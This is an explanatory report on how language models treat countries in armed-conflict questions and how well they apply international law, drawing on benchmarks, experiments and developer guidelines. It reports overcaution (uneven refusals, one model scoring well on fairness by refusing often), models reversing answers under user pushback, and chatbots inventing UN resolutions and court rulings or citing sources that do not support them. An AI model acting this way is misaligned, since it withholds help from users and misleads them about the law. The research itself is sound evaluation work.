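Suppose a country bombs its neighbour's missile base and says an attack was coming. A model classifies the raid twice, once with Norland as the attacker and once with Sudria.

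| Dimension | What the judge compares | Norland attacks | Sudria attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Loaded or neutral words | "Assault" | "Operation" | 1 |
| Severity | How serious and certain the violation sounds | "This is a grave violation" | "This may be a violation" | 2 |
| Argumentation | The arguments offered for each side | Ignores the claim of self-defence | Explains the claim of self-defence | 2 |
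| Normative reasoning | The legal standards applied | Articles 2(4) and 51 | Articles 2(4) and 51 | 0 |
| Attribution | Who gets the responsibility | "Norland bombed the base" | "The base came under fire" | 1 |

The total is 6 out of a possible 15. The judge reads every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and the final score is the average. If the second reading gives 5, this pair scores 5.5. Every difference comes from the model treating Sudria more gently for the same act. The score measures how unequal the two replies are, but not which is closer to the law.

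### What the seven models did

| Model | Countries in conflict or tension | Controls | Gap | Pairs with the premise rejected for one country only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 14.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 2.8% |
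| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 22.3% |

Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. This gap is more informative than the score itself, because two long replies always differ somewhat. To measure that difference, Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening line of some prompts without changing the countries. Rewording produced an average score of 2.54 on scenarios where swapping the countries produced 3.78, so about two-thirds of the apparent unfairness would have appeared without a swap. Someone who asks a chatbot about two countries' strikes and gets a harsher answer about one of them would therefore need to ask each question several times before concluding that the chatbot is biased.

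Differences in framing increased the most from the controls to the countries in conflict, followed by differences in attribution and severity. Unequal arguments were the most common difference, but they were almost as common for fictional countries.

The highest average scores were for China and Taiwan (5.33), Russia and Ukraine (5.24), Israel and Palestine (4.85), and Iran and Israel (4.56). Ethiopia and Eritrea had the lowest average among the real rivals, at 2.89. The two Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were especially uneven on pairs that included China. They scored 1.63 and 2.43 points higher on those pairs than on the other rivals, while no other model scored more than 0.55 points higher.

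The models tended to treat Israel better than Iran, Ukraine better than Russia, South Korea better than North Korea, and the United States better than China. Of the 259 comparisons between Iran and Israel, 171 favoured Israel, 22 favoured Iran and the rest favoured neither. The result for Israel and Palestine changed direction when the judge received a different prompt, so it does not support a reliable conclusion about that pair.

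### When a model disputes the facts for one country only

In one scenario, Saudi Arabia's air force bombs an apartment building and kills Yemeni civilians. Qwen3.5-397B's response began with the legal analysis. When the countries were swapped, its response began with an objection that Yemen's armed forces cannot drop 2,000-pound bombs, then analysed the act as a hypothetical. Both responses reached the same legal conclusion.

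Abboud and colleagues count an objection like this as uneven treatment when it appears in only one of the two replies. This happened in 22.3 percent of the smaller Qwen model's pairs and 14.2 percent of the larger one's. When the researchers excluded all pairs with a rejected premise, the two models' scores fell to 3.27 and 3.11, which removed most of the gap between their scores and the controls'.

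The objection about Yemen may well be right. A model's training can lead it to treat one version of a story as plausible and the other as absurd, depending on the countries involved. Both Qwen models treated the countries more evenly when the researchers told them to assume that the stated facts were true, which fits this explanation. Much of what looks like a preference for one country may therefore be a tendency to reject hypotheticals, which would need a different fix. Users still get unequal help, since one gets a legal analysis and the other first gets a discussion of whether the attack could happen.

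A false or evasive objection is worse. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China indicated that he was one. The reply appeared to correct the question but didn't answer it. A tester can tell the two kinds of objection apart by checking whether the correction is true and whether the model goes on to answer.

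### Why a refusal can be unfair

A model that analyses Norland's raid but declines to discuss Sudria's exposes only one government to criticism. Each reply may look reasonable on its own, so the unfairness appears only when the two are compared, which many tests of bias don't do.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how bias tests miss uneven refusal. The researchers asked three models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental illness, and varied whether the person was American or North Korean. One model, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones. Bias tests often discard refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the data. Putting the refusals back made the North Koreans appear better treated, because most of the scoring tools that could tell biased replies from unbiased ones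 rated a polite refusal as harmless. The other two models never refused, so the study provides little evidence of how common uneven refusal is.

Refusals can also depend on who made the model. When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the four Chinese-made models refused between 10 and 60 percent of them, while the other models refused less than 3 percent. The difference was much smaller on less sensitive topics. Chinese regulation is a likely reason, though the study cannot prove it.

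Poli-Bias does compare refusals, but a model can score well by refusing to answer for both countries. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of the seven models partly because it did this so often. It declined to answer 21.1 percent of the prompts about countries in conflict or tension, but it refused one version and answered the other in only 3.8 percent of pairs. A model that refused every question about war would look very fair on this test, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to know the law.

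### Can an AI judge measure bias?

The judge model might itself be biased, so Abboud and colleagues had a second model, GLM-4.7, score everything again. Its scores were higher, but they ranked the seven models almost identically and supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. When the researchers hid the countries' names from both judges in a sample of replies, Claude's scores for countries in conflict or tension fell by only 0.25 points.

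Two human annotators scored fifty pairs without seeing the AI judges' work. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.75, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. Half of the sample was the pairs on which the two AI judges disagreed most. On the other half, which the researchers chose at random, those figures were 0.81 and 0.69. Claude's scores are therefore a fair guide to averages but a poor guide to any single pair. Claude gave the same total in both reading orders only 44 percent of the time.

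The models rated severity from 1 to 10, so these answers can be compared without a judge. Ratings before and after the swap differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.22 points for the controls. The gap between these averages is small, partly because most ratings were already near 10, but it appeared in all seven models.

The findings about which country the models favour are less certain. In the sample with hidden names, the share of pairs favouring Israel fell from 78 to 50 percent, and the share favouring the United States fell from 79 to 54 percent. The judge may have been biased about the countries, or it may have needed to know which countries were involved to detect the slant. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

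The test is also limited to single questions in English, and leaves out the closed commercial models that most people use. Developers run their own even-handedness tests, but Abboud and colleagues think these often overlook differences in wording and legal reasoning.

### Where the preferences come from

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In pre-training, a "base" model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, the developer teaches that model to follow instructions, answer helpfully and refuse some requests. Researchers had generally assumed that political bias came from the pre-training text. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, May 2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven open-weight models and concluded that the bias came mainly from post-training.

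In one scenario, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft in its airspace and kills the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the incursion deliberate. The model had to choose which country "acted more justifiably", and then which acted less justifiably. If it had a real preference, it should name a different country the second time, so the main analysis used only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the answer usually changed.

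The researchers measured the probability a model gave each answer and expressed the result in log-odds. Zero means the model leans neither way, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China as a base model, which is close to neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 for China.

Six of the seven models shifted in the direction that the researchers associate with the developer's country. Seven coin tosses would give a result at least that lopsided one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. For the American and French models, that direction means away from China, not necessarily towards the developer's country. The chat model from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 for France in English and favoured France only in French (+0.45). Those figures are doubtful, because in English the model gave most of its probability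 to words other than the two permitted answers.

Qwen's lean was also weaker in more natural conditions. When it explained its reasoning before choosing, its score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its choices split almost evenly because it tended to pick whichever country came second. Telling it to be neutral cut its preference on the "more justifiably" question by more than half but did not eliminate it.

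"Justifiably" need not mean "lawfully", so a model might choose the country that fired even if it would label the shooting illegal but understandable. The study therefore shows a preference between countries, not a legal verdict.

Bladon and Bent do not know which part of post-training causes the shift or whether any developer intended it. They also accept that a base model may have preferences that their test does not bring out. This matters because there is good evidence that training text also has an effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of one open-weight model extra pre-training and then the same standard post-training, so any difference between the copies must have come from the text. After extra pre-training on only 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese government, the model's answers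 in Chinese were more favourable to that government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect.

The title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* overstates the case. Post-training can create a preference or bring out an existing one, but the training text can also be the source.

Models do not always favour their developer's country either. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, and swapped the nationalities of the user and the person affected. Models from both countries were slightly more likely to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others, and there was no sign that the developer's country changed this. Refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides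 differed by less than two percentage points. The requests concerned promotions, licences and influence as well as governments, so the results are only indirect evidence about wars.

### The same war in 112 languages

The user's language can matter as much as the countries' names. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, September 2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each model judged each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 answers.

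Ten statements lean towards Russia and ten towards Ukraine. The score is the average agreement with the first group minus the average agreement with the second, on a scale from −100 to 100. It was negative in every language, so the models leaned towards Ukraine everywhere, but by different amounts:

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
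| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

In countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia, people also tended to view Russia more favourably, and governments tended to give Ukraine less support in UN votes. Chupilkin suggests that each side's wartime messages may have spread into the text models learn from, but does not trace any particular message into the training data.

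Weak language skills might explain part of the pattern. If a model handles Sango poorly, it may give middling answers to every statement, which moves the score towards zero and looks like sympathy for Russia. Chupilkin generated and checked the translations automatically, so some may be poor. Neither problem easily explains the gap of 25 points between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have plenty of written text.

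Only three of the twenty statements come close to addressing the law on going to war: that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO, that Russia's intervention was necessary to protect Russian speakers, and that Ukraine's resistance was necessary to protect its people from occupation. The others cover subjects such as motives, sanctions, Crimea and the terms of a fair peace. The published scores combine all these subjects, so the differences across the 112 languages do not show whether any model called the invasion lawful in one language and unlawful in another.

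Asking in a country's own language does not reliably favour that country. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) found that the language of a question changed how four open-weight models handled Russian disinformation, but the changes did not always match the politics associated with a model's main training language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's origin and its language are also hard to separate, because a company's location affects the text it uses for training, the languages it supports and the local rules it follows.

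### Even-handed and wrong

A model can be consistent and still be wrong about the law. For example, it could give every user the answer that a state may bomb any neighbour building a dangerous weapon. The answer would be the same for Norland and Sudria in 112 languages, so the model would pass every test of consistency. Inconsistency is more informative, because if two replies reach opposite conclusions on the same legally relevant facts, at least one must be wrong.

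When a test uses real countries, the relevant facts may differ between them. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish two standards in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. The first requires equal treatment of everyone. The second compares a model's picture of each country with that country's actual record, so an unbiased answer about Russia can differ from one about France. They prefer the second for international relations. In one of their tests, four older models voted as each permanent member on 66 resolutions that the Security Council had failed to adopt. When voting as the Western members, the models were more supportive than those countries had actually been.

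Neither standard is enough for a legal question. The same rule should apply to every country, but the facts may differ. On imminence, for example, O'Meara's *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against ‘imminent’ armed attacks* examines scholarship and state practice that consider several contextual indicators, not just time. Under Bethlehem's test, which JUSTICE quotes, a continuing pattern of attacks counts. If Sudria has attacked Norland three times in two years and Norland has never attacked anyone, the same movement of missiles may justify a strike by Norland but not one by Sudria. A model that gives different answers for the two countries may be applying the same rule to their different histories.

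A country's status can also matter, because Article 2(4) protects states and governments disagree about whether Taiwan, Palestine and Kosovo are states. That might justify some differences in Poli-Bias, but Abboud and colleagues found that all seven models still had gaps of 0.51 to 1.85 points without those three pairs. A country's history also doesn't explain why a model would call the same bombing an "operation" in one reply and an "assault" in the other.

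A tester can account for real differences between the countries by stating the relevant facts in the prompt, such as who had attacked whom, what the intelligence showed and whether talks were still possible, and then swapping only the names. If the answer still changes, the change comes from the names or from the model's assumptions about the countries. With a real strike, the tester can ask the model which fact makes the difference, then change that fact and see whether the answer changes.

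## Can a model apply international law?

A model can treat Norland and Sudria exactly alike and still misunderstand the law. Researchers have tested how well models apply legal rules, using a war-crimes appeal, a car accident, difficult domestic cases and questions about customary law. None of these tests covers when a state may go to war, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model can judge whether a strike was legal.

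### A war-crimes appeal

In 2011 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, of helping Bosnian Serb forces commit war crimes. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. A year later, in another case, the chamber held that the law contained no such requirement.

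The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn based an experiment on the case, which they ran first with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The experiment used four versions of the appeal, varying the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent either required specific direction, which favoured overturning the conviction, or did not, which favoured upholding it. A defendant's remorse has little or no bearing on that legal question, so someone who follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

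The materials also included the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute and the trial judgment. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
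| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges upheld 93 percent of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56 percent when the defendant was sympathetic. The defendant's character made no significant difference to GPT-4o or the students. A precedent against conviction lowered the share of convictions GPT-4o upheld from 98 to 76 percent, and the share the students upheld from 92 to 60 percent. The judges' share rose from 65 to 86 percent, although the precedent should have lowered it.

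Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly". That is generous, since the model still upheld three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so these decisions were not necessarily legal errors, but the students followed the precedent more closely. GPT-4o may generally tend to uphold convictions, perhaps because appeal courts usually uphold the decisions they review.

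The judges' results are also fragile. Only about eight judges decided each version, and they had an hour. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did. But 25 runs of one model are not equivalent to 25 judges with different careers and opinions. When the researchers repeated all 100 runs with the same settings, 24 results changed.

Telling GPT-4o to behave more like a human judge had little success. When told to take sympathy into account, it still gave sympathy no significant weight, and its answers stopped following the precedent. When told to decide as a legal realist, a judge who considers the practical and moral consequences of a ruling, it found realist reasons for the same result. But the defendant's character did affect its answers when the researchers asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Asking a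 model to "act as a judge" may therefore produce a different legal opinion from asking for a scholar's view.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so Posner and Saran repeated the appeal with newer models and different settings. In twelve of fourteen repetitions, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character. Llama 4 Scout's decisions varied with both. GPT-4.1's decisions were closer to the judges', and at one setting they tended to go against the precedent.

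GPT-4o received summaries of the precedent and the trial judgment because the full texts were too long for it. The researchers suggest that the summaries removed subtle cues about the defendant's character, which would explain why some newer models responded to sympathy and GPT-4o did not. However, those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism*. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. She can recover all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. In Wyoming, a firm rule requires the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard that favors the state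 with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment treated as the state where both parties lived.

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. Sixty-one federal judges had chosen it 52 percent of the time. Some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

When the judges departed from the expected answer, they tended to avoid Kansas law, which capped damages. It was the expected answer in 46 percent of their cases, but they chose it in only 31 percent. They avoided it more under the standard than under the rule. They may have thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages, and a standard gives a judge more room to act on that view.

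When the expected answer is well known, a model's agreement with it is also weak evidence of reasoning. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 110 US Supreme Court cases that had divided the judges. Without any information about a particular judge, the models gave the majority's answer about 91 percent of the time. The cases date from 2005 to 2025, so the models may have learned the outcomes in training.

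The researchers then gave the models a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy and asked how that judge would decide. The models were right 83 percent of the time for judges in the majority but only 41 percent of the time for dissenters. Models may also misreport minority views about a strike. If a user asks how a restrictivist who requires an actual attack would judge Norland's raid, a model may answer with the more common view that an imminent attack is enough.

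### Is the more obedient judge the better one?

For *formalists*, who think judges should apply the law as written, the models' results look like an improvement, because a murderer's charm should not change what the law of murder requires. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law told judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee. Many of the judges also weighed public safety and the seriousness of the charge. An algorithm predicted flight better than the judges did, and using it could have reduced jailing by 42 percent without increasing crime.

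Legal realists reply that judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would have absurd or cruel results, and that the public accepts courts partly for this reason. Posner made this point by asking an audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* *Judge AI*, by Posner and Saran, treats GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as decisive evidence that it is not the better judge.

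That argument is inconclusive, because students could be better than judges at applying a supplied precedent and much worse at managing a trial or recognising when a precedent should not apply. The judges' behaviour in the war-crimes appeal also does not look wise. Horvat's work for reconciliation might justify a shorter sentence, but it is hard to see why it should change the legal definition of aiding a crime.

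The realist defence is also weaker for a model that answers a user's question. A judge can spare someone an injustice by bending a rule, but a model that calls a strike lawful because the attacker deserved sympathy only misinforms the reader. Disregarding sympathy is therefore a strength in such a model, but whether a model this competent should give a verdict is a separate question.

Realism also gives a reason to doubt a model's predictions of what a court would decide. Posner argues that models learn the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, but not everything that influences their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy evidently influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their reasons. A model trained on such opinions could state the law accurately and still be wrong about Norland's chances in court.

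### No precedent on imminence

The precedent in the war-crimes appeal resolved the legal question, although it was not binding. A model has no such ruling to follow when asked whether Norland could bomb submarines three weeks before an expected attack, because the International Court of Justice has expressly left the issue of imminent attacks open. A model that usually follows authority may then give too much weight to a sentence that only seems to settle the matter, as Perplexity's Sonar Pro did when it cited *Nicaragua* on whether an attack by Iran was imminent.

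The appeal was also easier because the facts were agreed. Nobody had to work out what Perišić's fictional counterparts knew, whereas governments dispute what Iran intended and keep much of the evidence secret.

Imminence also resembles South Dakota's standard more than Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard always requires the law of the state where both people lived, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. GPT-5's perfect score under that standard shows that it consistently chose one reading. A model could just as consistently measure imminence by nearness in time and never mention the last-chance test, but that consistency would not make its reading correct.

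A test of international law itself produced much lower scores. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on realistic disputes over the right to water. The models had to identify the legal issue, recall the rule, apply it and propose remedies. They scored about 50 to 57 percent overall, and on the questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting violations. The test is a pilot, and the lawyers who checked it did not find every question accurate, so faulty questions may explain some of the models' apparent mistakes. Still, the results suggest that a model's success at applying a precedent it has been given is a poor guide to how well it will do when it must also find and connect the rules.

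### How far an advocate can sway a model

A judge should listen to both sides but should not rule for one just because it has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how well models meet that standard. They used fifteen cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, which meant that competent lawyers could defend either result.

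GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments for both sides of every case, 1,200 in all. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, then chose a winner. The study tested twenty judge models or settings in about 24,000 trials.

Each advocate appeared at random on either side of each case, so if the quality of the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from an even split as

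*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 trials out of 100, *p* is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25, which means that the stronger advocate won 25 percentage points more often than chance.

Every judge model was persuadable. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, the figure ranged from 63 to over 90 percent. Some persuadability is desirable, because a better argument may contain a better legal point. When GPT-4o received a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case, it won somewhat more often, so legal content mattered a little.

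The order of the arguments should not matter, but when the researchers reversed it, the winner changed in 11 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58 percent with GPT-5 nano, a small model run on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5 nano had seemed to be one of the hardest judges to persuade, probably because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a better advocate made little difference.

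Another test resembled a conversation with a user who pushes back. The judge model first decided a case without any arguments, then read an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 percent of the time when it saw only the new argument, but 55 percent when the prompt also included its earlier answer. Including the earlier answer made GPT-5.1 slightly less likely to change. If a model reverses its answer about a strike after a user objects, that is therefore poor evidence that the objection was sound.

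Human judgement is also an unreliable benchmark for these arguments. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. GPT-4o usually lost when the models judged, but neither graduate ranked it last.

Arguments that relied mainly on a law's text also did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. If this held for Article 51, restrictivists might have an advantage when they argue from the words "if an armed attack occurs". But Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them, in which case arguments from purpose did worse only because they were made in weaker cases.

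In a real dispute over the use of force, the two governments' arguments may differ greatly in quality. One may publish a long memorandum in English by experienced lawyers, while the other sends a short letter in translation. A model could favour the better-drafted case even if it is not biased towards either country.

### Looking for customary law

Much of the law on striking first is customary, so a model cannot simply look it up in a treaty. In 2025, Ashley Deeks, who wrote the Oxford handbook chapter on pre-emption, and the American law professor Duncan Hollis tested how well ChatGPT and Meta AI could identify customary rules. Posner and Saran cite the study as finding that the models performed effectively. That is fair for the models' general statements of law, but the evidence the models gave was often wrong.

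ChatGPT correctly stated that customary international law prohibits torture but does not yet prohibit the death penalty. It also rejected the claim that custom lets every state claim a territorial sea of fifteen nautical miles, since the accepted limit is twelve. It found a 2017 Nigerian law against torture that a foreign lawyer might easily have missed. In a separate test, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot each drafted a creditable treaty to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

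When the two lawyers asked for sources, ChatGPT could not support some of its claims. It had listed Australia among the countries that objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, but the documents it offered showed only that Australia supported a twelve-mile limit for itself. When pressed, ChatGPT withdrew the claim. It had also said that ten countries, including Kenya, Indonesia and Mexico, supported a rule on when a state is responsible for armed groups it controls. Its only source was a set of guidelines on violence against gay and transgender people in Africa. When the lawyers asked for a better source, it cited an African Union meeting whose record did not mention the subject.

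Meta AI invented a 2019 UN resolution and an International Court of Justice ruling on the death penalty. It also misidentified the *Nicaragua* case as a 2001 US Supreme Court decision.

ChatGPT's conclusions changed much less under pressure than its citations did. It was right to keep its answer on the death penalty when the lawyers suggested treating the countries that still execute people as exceptions to a general ban, and to maintain that torture was illegal when they pointed out that some states use harsh interrogation. But it also kept its rule on armed groups after its evidence for the ten countries had been discredited, which suggests that the answer had never depended on that evidence.

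ChatGPT produced two accounts of how it reached its conclusions, in separate conversations. The first was the textbook method of examining states' practice and legal beliefs. According to the second, it predicts likely words from patterns in its training text and does not reassess the evidence for a customary rule. The second account is closer to how such a system works when it has not searched for sources.

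These chatbots date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can search the web and open the documents they cite. That should reduce invented sources, but they still can't find evidence that states never published. An answer about the law on imminence still needs checking against what each government said, especially if it lists many countries and links to only one document.

### When the answers feed back into the law

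Deeks and Hollis were most concerned about what happens if people come to treat models' answers as the law. Customary international law depends on what states do and say, but models learn from whatever text is plentiful. Scholars and campaign groups publish far more about international law than most foreign ministries do, so a model may present a view popular among these writers as one that states have accepted. Deeks and Hollis had no data on how often this happens.

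A model's mistake about customary international law could eventually become true. Suppose an official in Norland asks a model whether the last-chance test of imminence is part of customary international law. The model has learned from many articles that favour the test and few government statements, so it answers yes. The official copies the answer into Norland's letter to the UN Security Council. The letter is now evidence of custom, and later models may train on it.

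Governments have always borrowed legal views from textbooks, some of them wrong, and a state may adopt a view from any source. AI models could spread errors on a larger scale, because if officials in forty ministries ask the same few models, one error can reach all forty and look like independent agreement. The law on force is especially exposed because so few states comment publicly on most uses of force that a handful of letters can alter the apparent balance of opinion.

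Deeks and Hollis also warned that states would have a reason to plant material for models to learn from. A government that expects to strike first could flood the internet with articles describing its preferred rule as settled. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news makes this plausible, but it measured attitudes to a government, not statements of law. The researchers also put the articles directly into the training text, whereas a government would have to get its articles into a far larger collection, where they might have much less effect.

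States are supposed to publish their legal views, and a foreign ministry that does so under its own name is contributing to the law in the normal way. The danger is that a ministry will repeat its view in disguise, for example by paying for a hundred articles that appear independent. However many articles repeat Norland's claim, they are evidence of only one state's view, so a model is harder to mislead if it counts the states that have taken a position rather than the documents that repeat it.

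## What AI developers tell their models to do

When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude whether a strike was legal, the answer depends partly on how the developer has told the model to handle disputed questions. OpenAI publishes its instructions as the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Both companies address war through general rules about politics, evidence and honesty.

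These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully follow its rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. A bad answer about Iran may therefore come from a bad rule or from the model's failure to follow a good one.

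### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It reorganised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

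OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) says that a model asked whether the earth is flat should give the well-supported answer and lend no weight to views without factual support. If a topic has several serious perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to the evidence for it. On moral questions, it should generally provide context, including the relevant laws, without taking a stance, but it should say clearly that violations of fundamental rights are wrong.

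The rule about proportion guards against false balance. But OpenAI treats law here as background to a moral question, while someone who asks about a strike may be asking about the law itself. The model must then decide whether to treat the question as a factual one with a supported answer or as a topic with several perspectives.

Since February 2025, OpenAI has told its models not to steer users towards an agenda, including by refusing to engage with controversial topics.

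In a separate rule on legal, medical and financial advice, OpenAI tells the model to give information but leave "definitive advice" to a licensed professional. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up. OpenAI approves of a reply that names the typical cause and suggests seeing a doctor if necessary, and disapproves of the flat diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension." It would be a mistake for a cautious model to apply this rule to the strikes on Iran and say only "consult a lawyer" to a newspaper reader, who has no legal problem of their own for a lawyer to solve. A soldier who asks whether to disobey an order to take part does have one, and the model should tell them that a military lawyer can advise on it.

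OpenAI also ranks its rules by who may change them. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists objectivity as a user-level rule, so a user can ask the model to argue one side. The limit on professional advice is a developer-level rule, so a company building a product on the model can relax it, but an ordinary user cannot. A company selling research tools to international lawyers could therefore have the model give firmer opinions than ChatGPT does.

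The 2026 revision adds that a user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user served in Norland's air force, and the user asks whether Norland's raid was legal. The model may use more technical language because of the user's background, but it should not make the raid sound more lawful. If the user says, "Write the best defence of the raid for a debate," the model can write one.

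According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI also revised the rules on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. It added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to the models in Opper's polls that had no information about the war.

### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who must serve people on all sides of a dispute. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and not volunteer its opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its view, Claude may politely decline to share it while admitting that it has one.

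Claude's constitution adds that reticence does not excuse "false balance". Reticence is meant mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the answer plainly even if some people dislike it. The constitution also treats giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. By that standard, "the legality of the strikes is complex and contested" is a poor answer if the model could have said how opinion divides.

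Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) had listed six more specific aims, including that Claude should avoid "unsolicited political opinions", remain factually accurate on any topic, and be able to put each side's case in terms that side would recognise. Claude should also represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". A dispute over the meaning of Article 51 is not quite empirical or moral, because lawyers on both sides can agree on every fact and on the morality of a raid and still disagree about whether a treaty allowed it.

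This aim also applies only to what is "unsolicited", so it gives Claude no reason to withhold an answer from someone who asks whether a strike was lawful.

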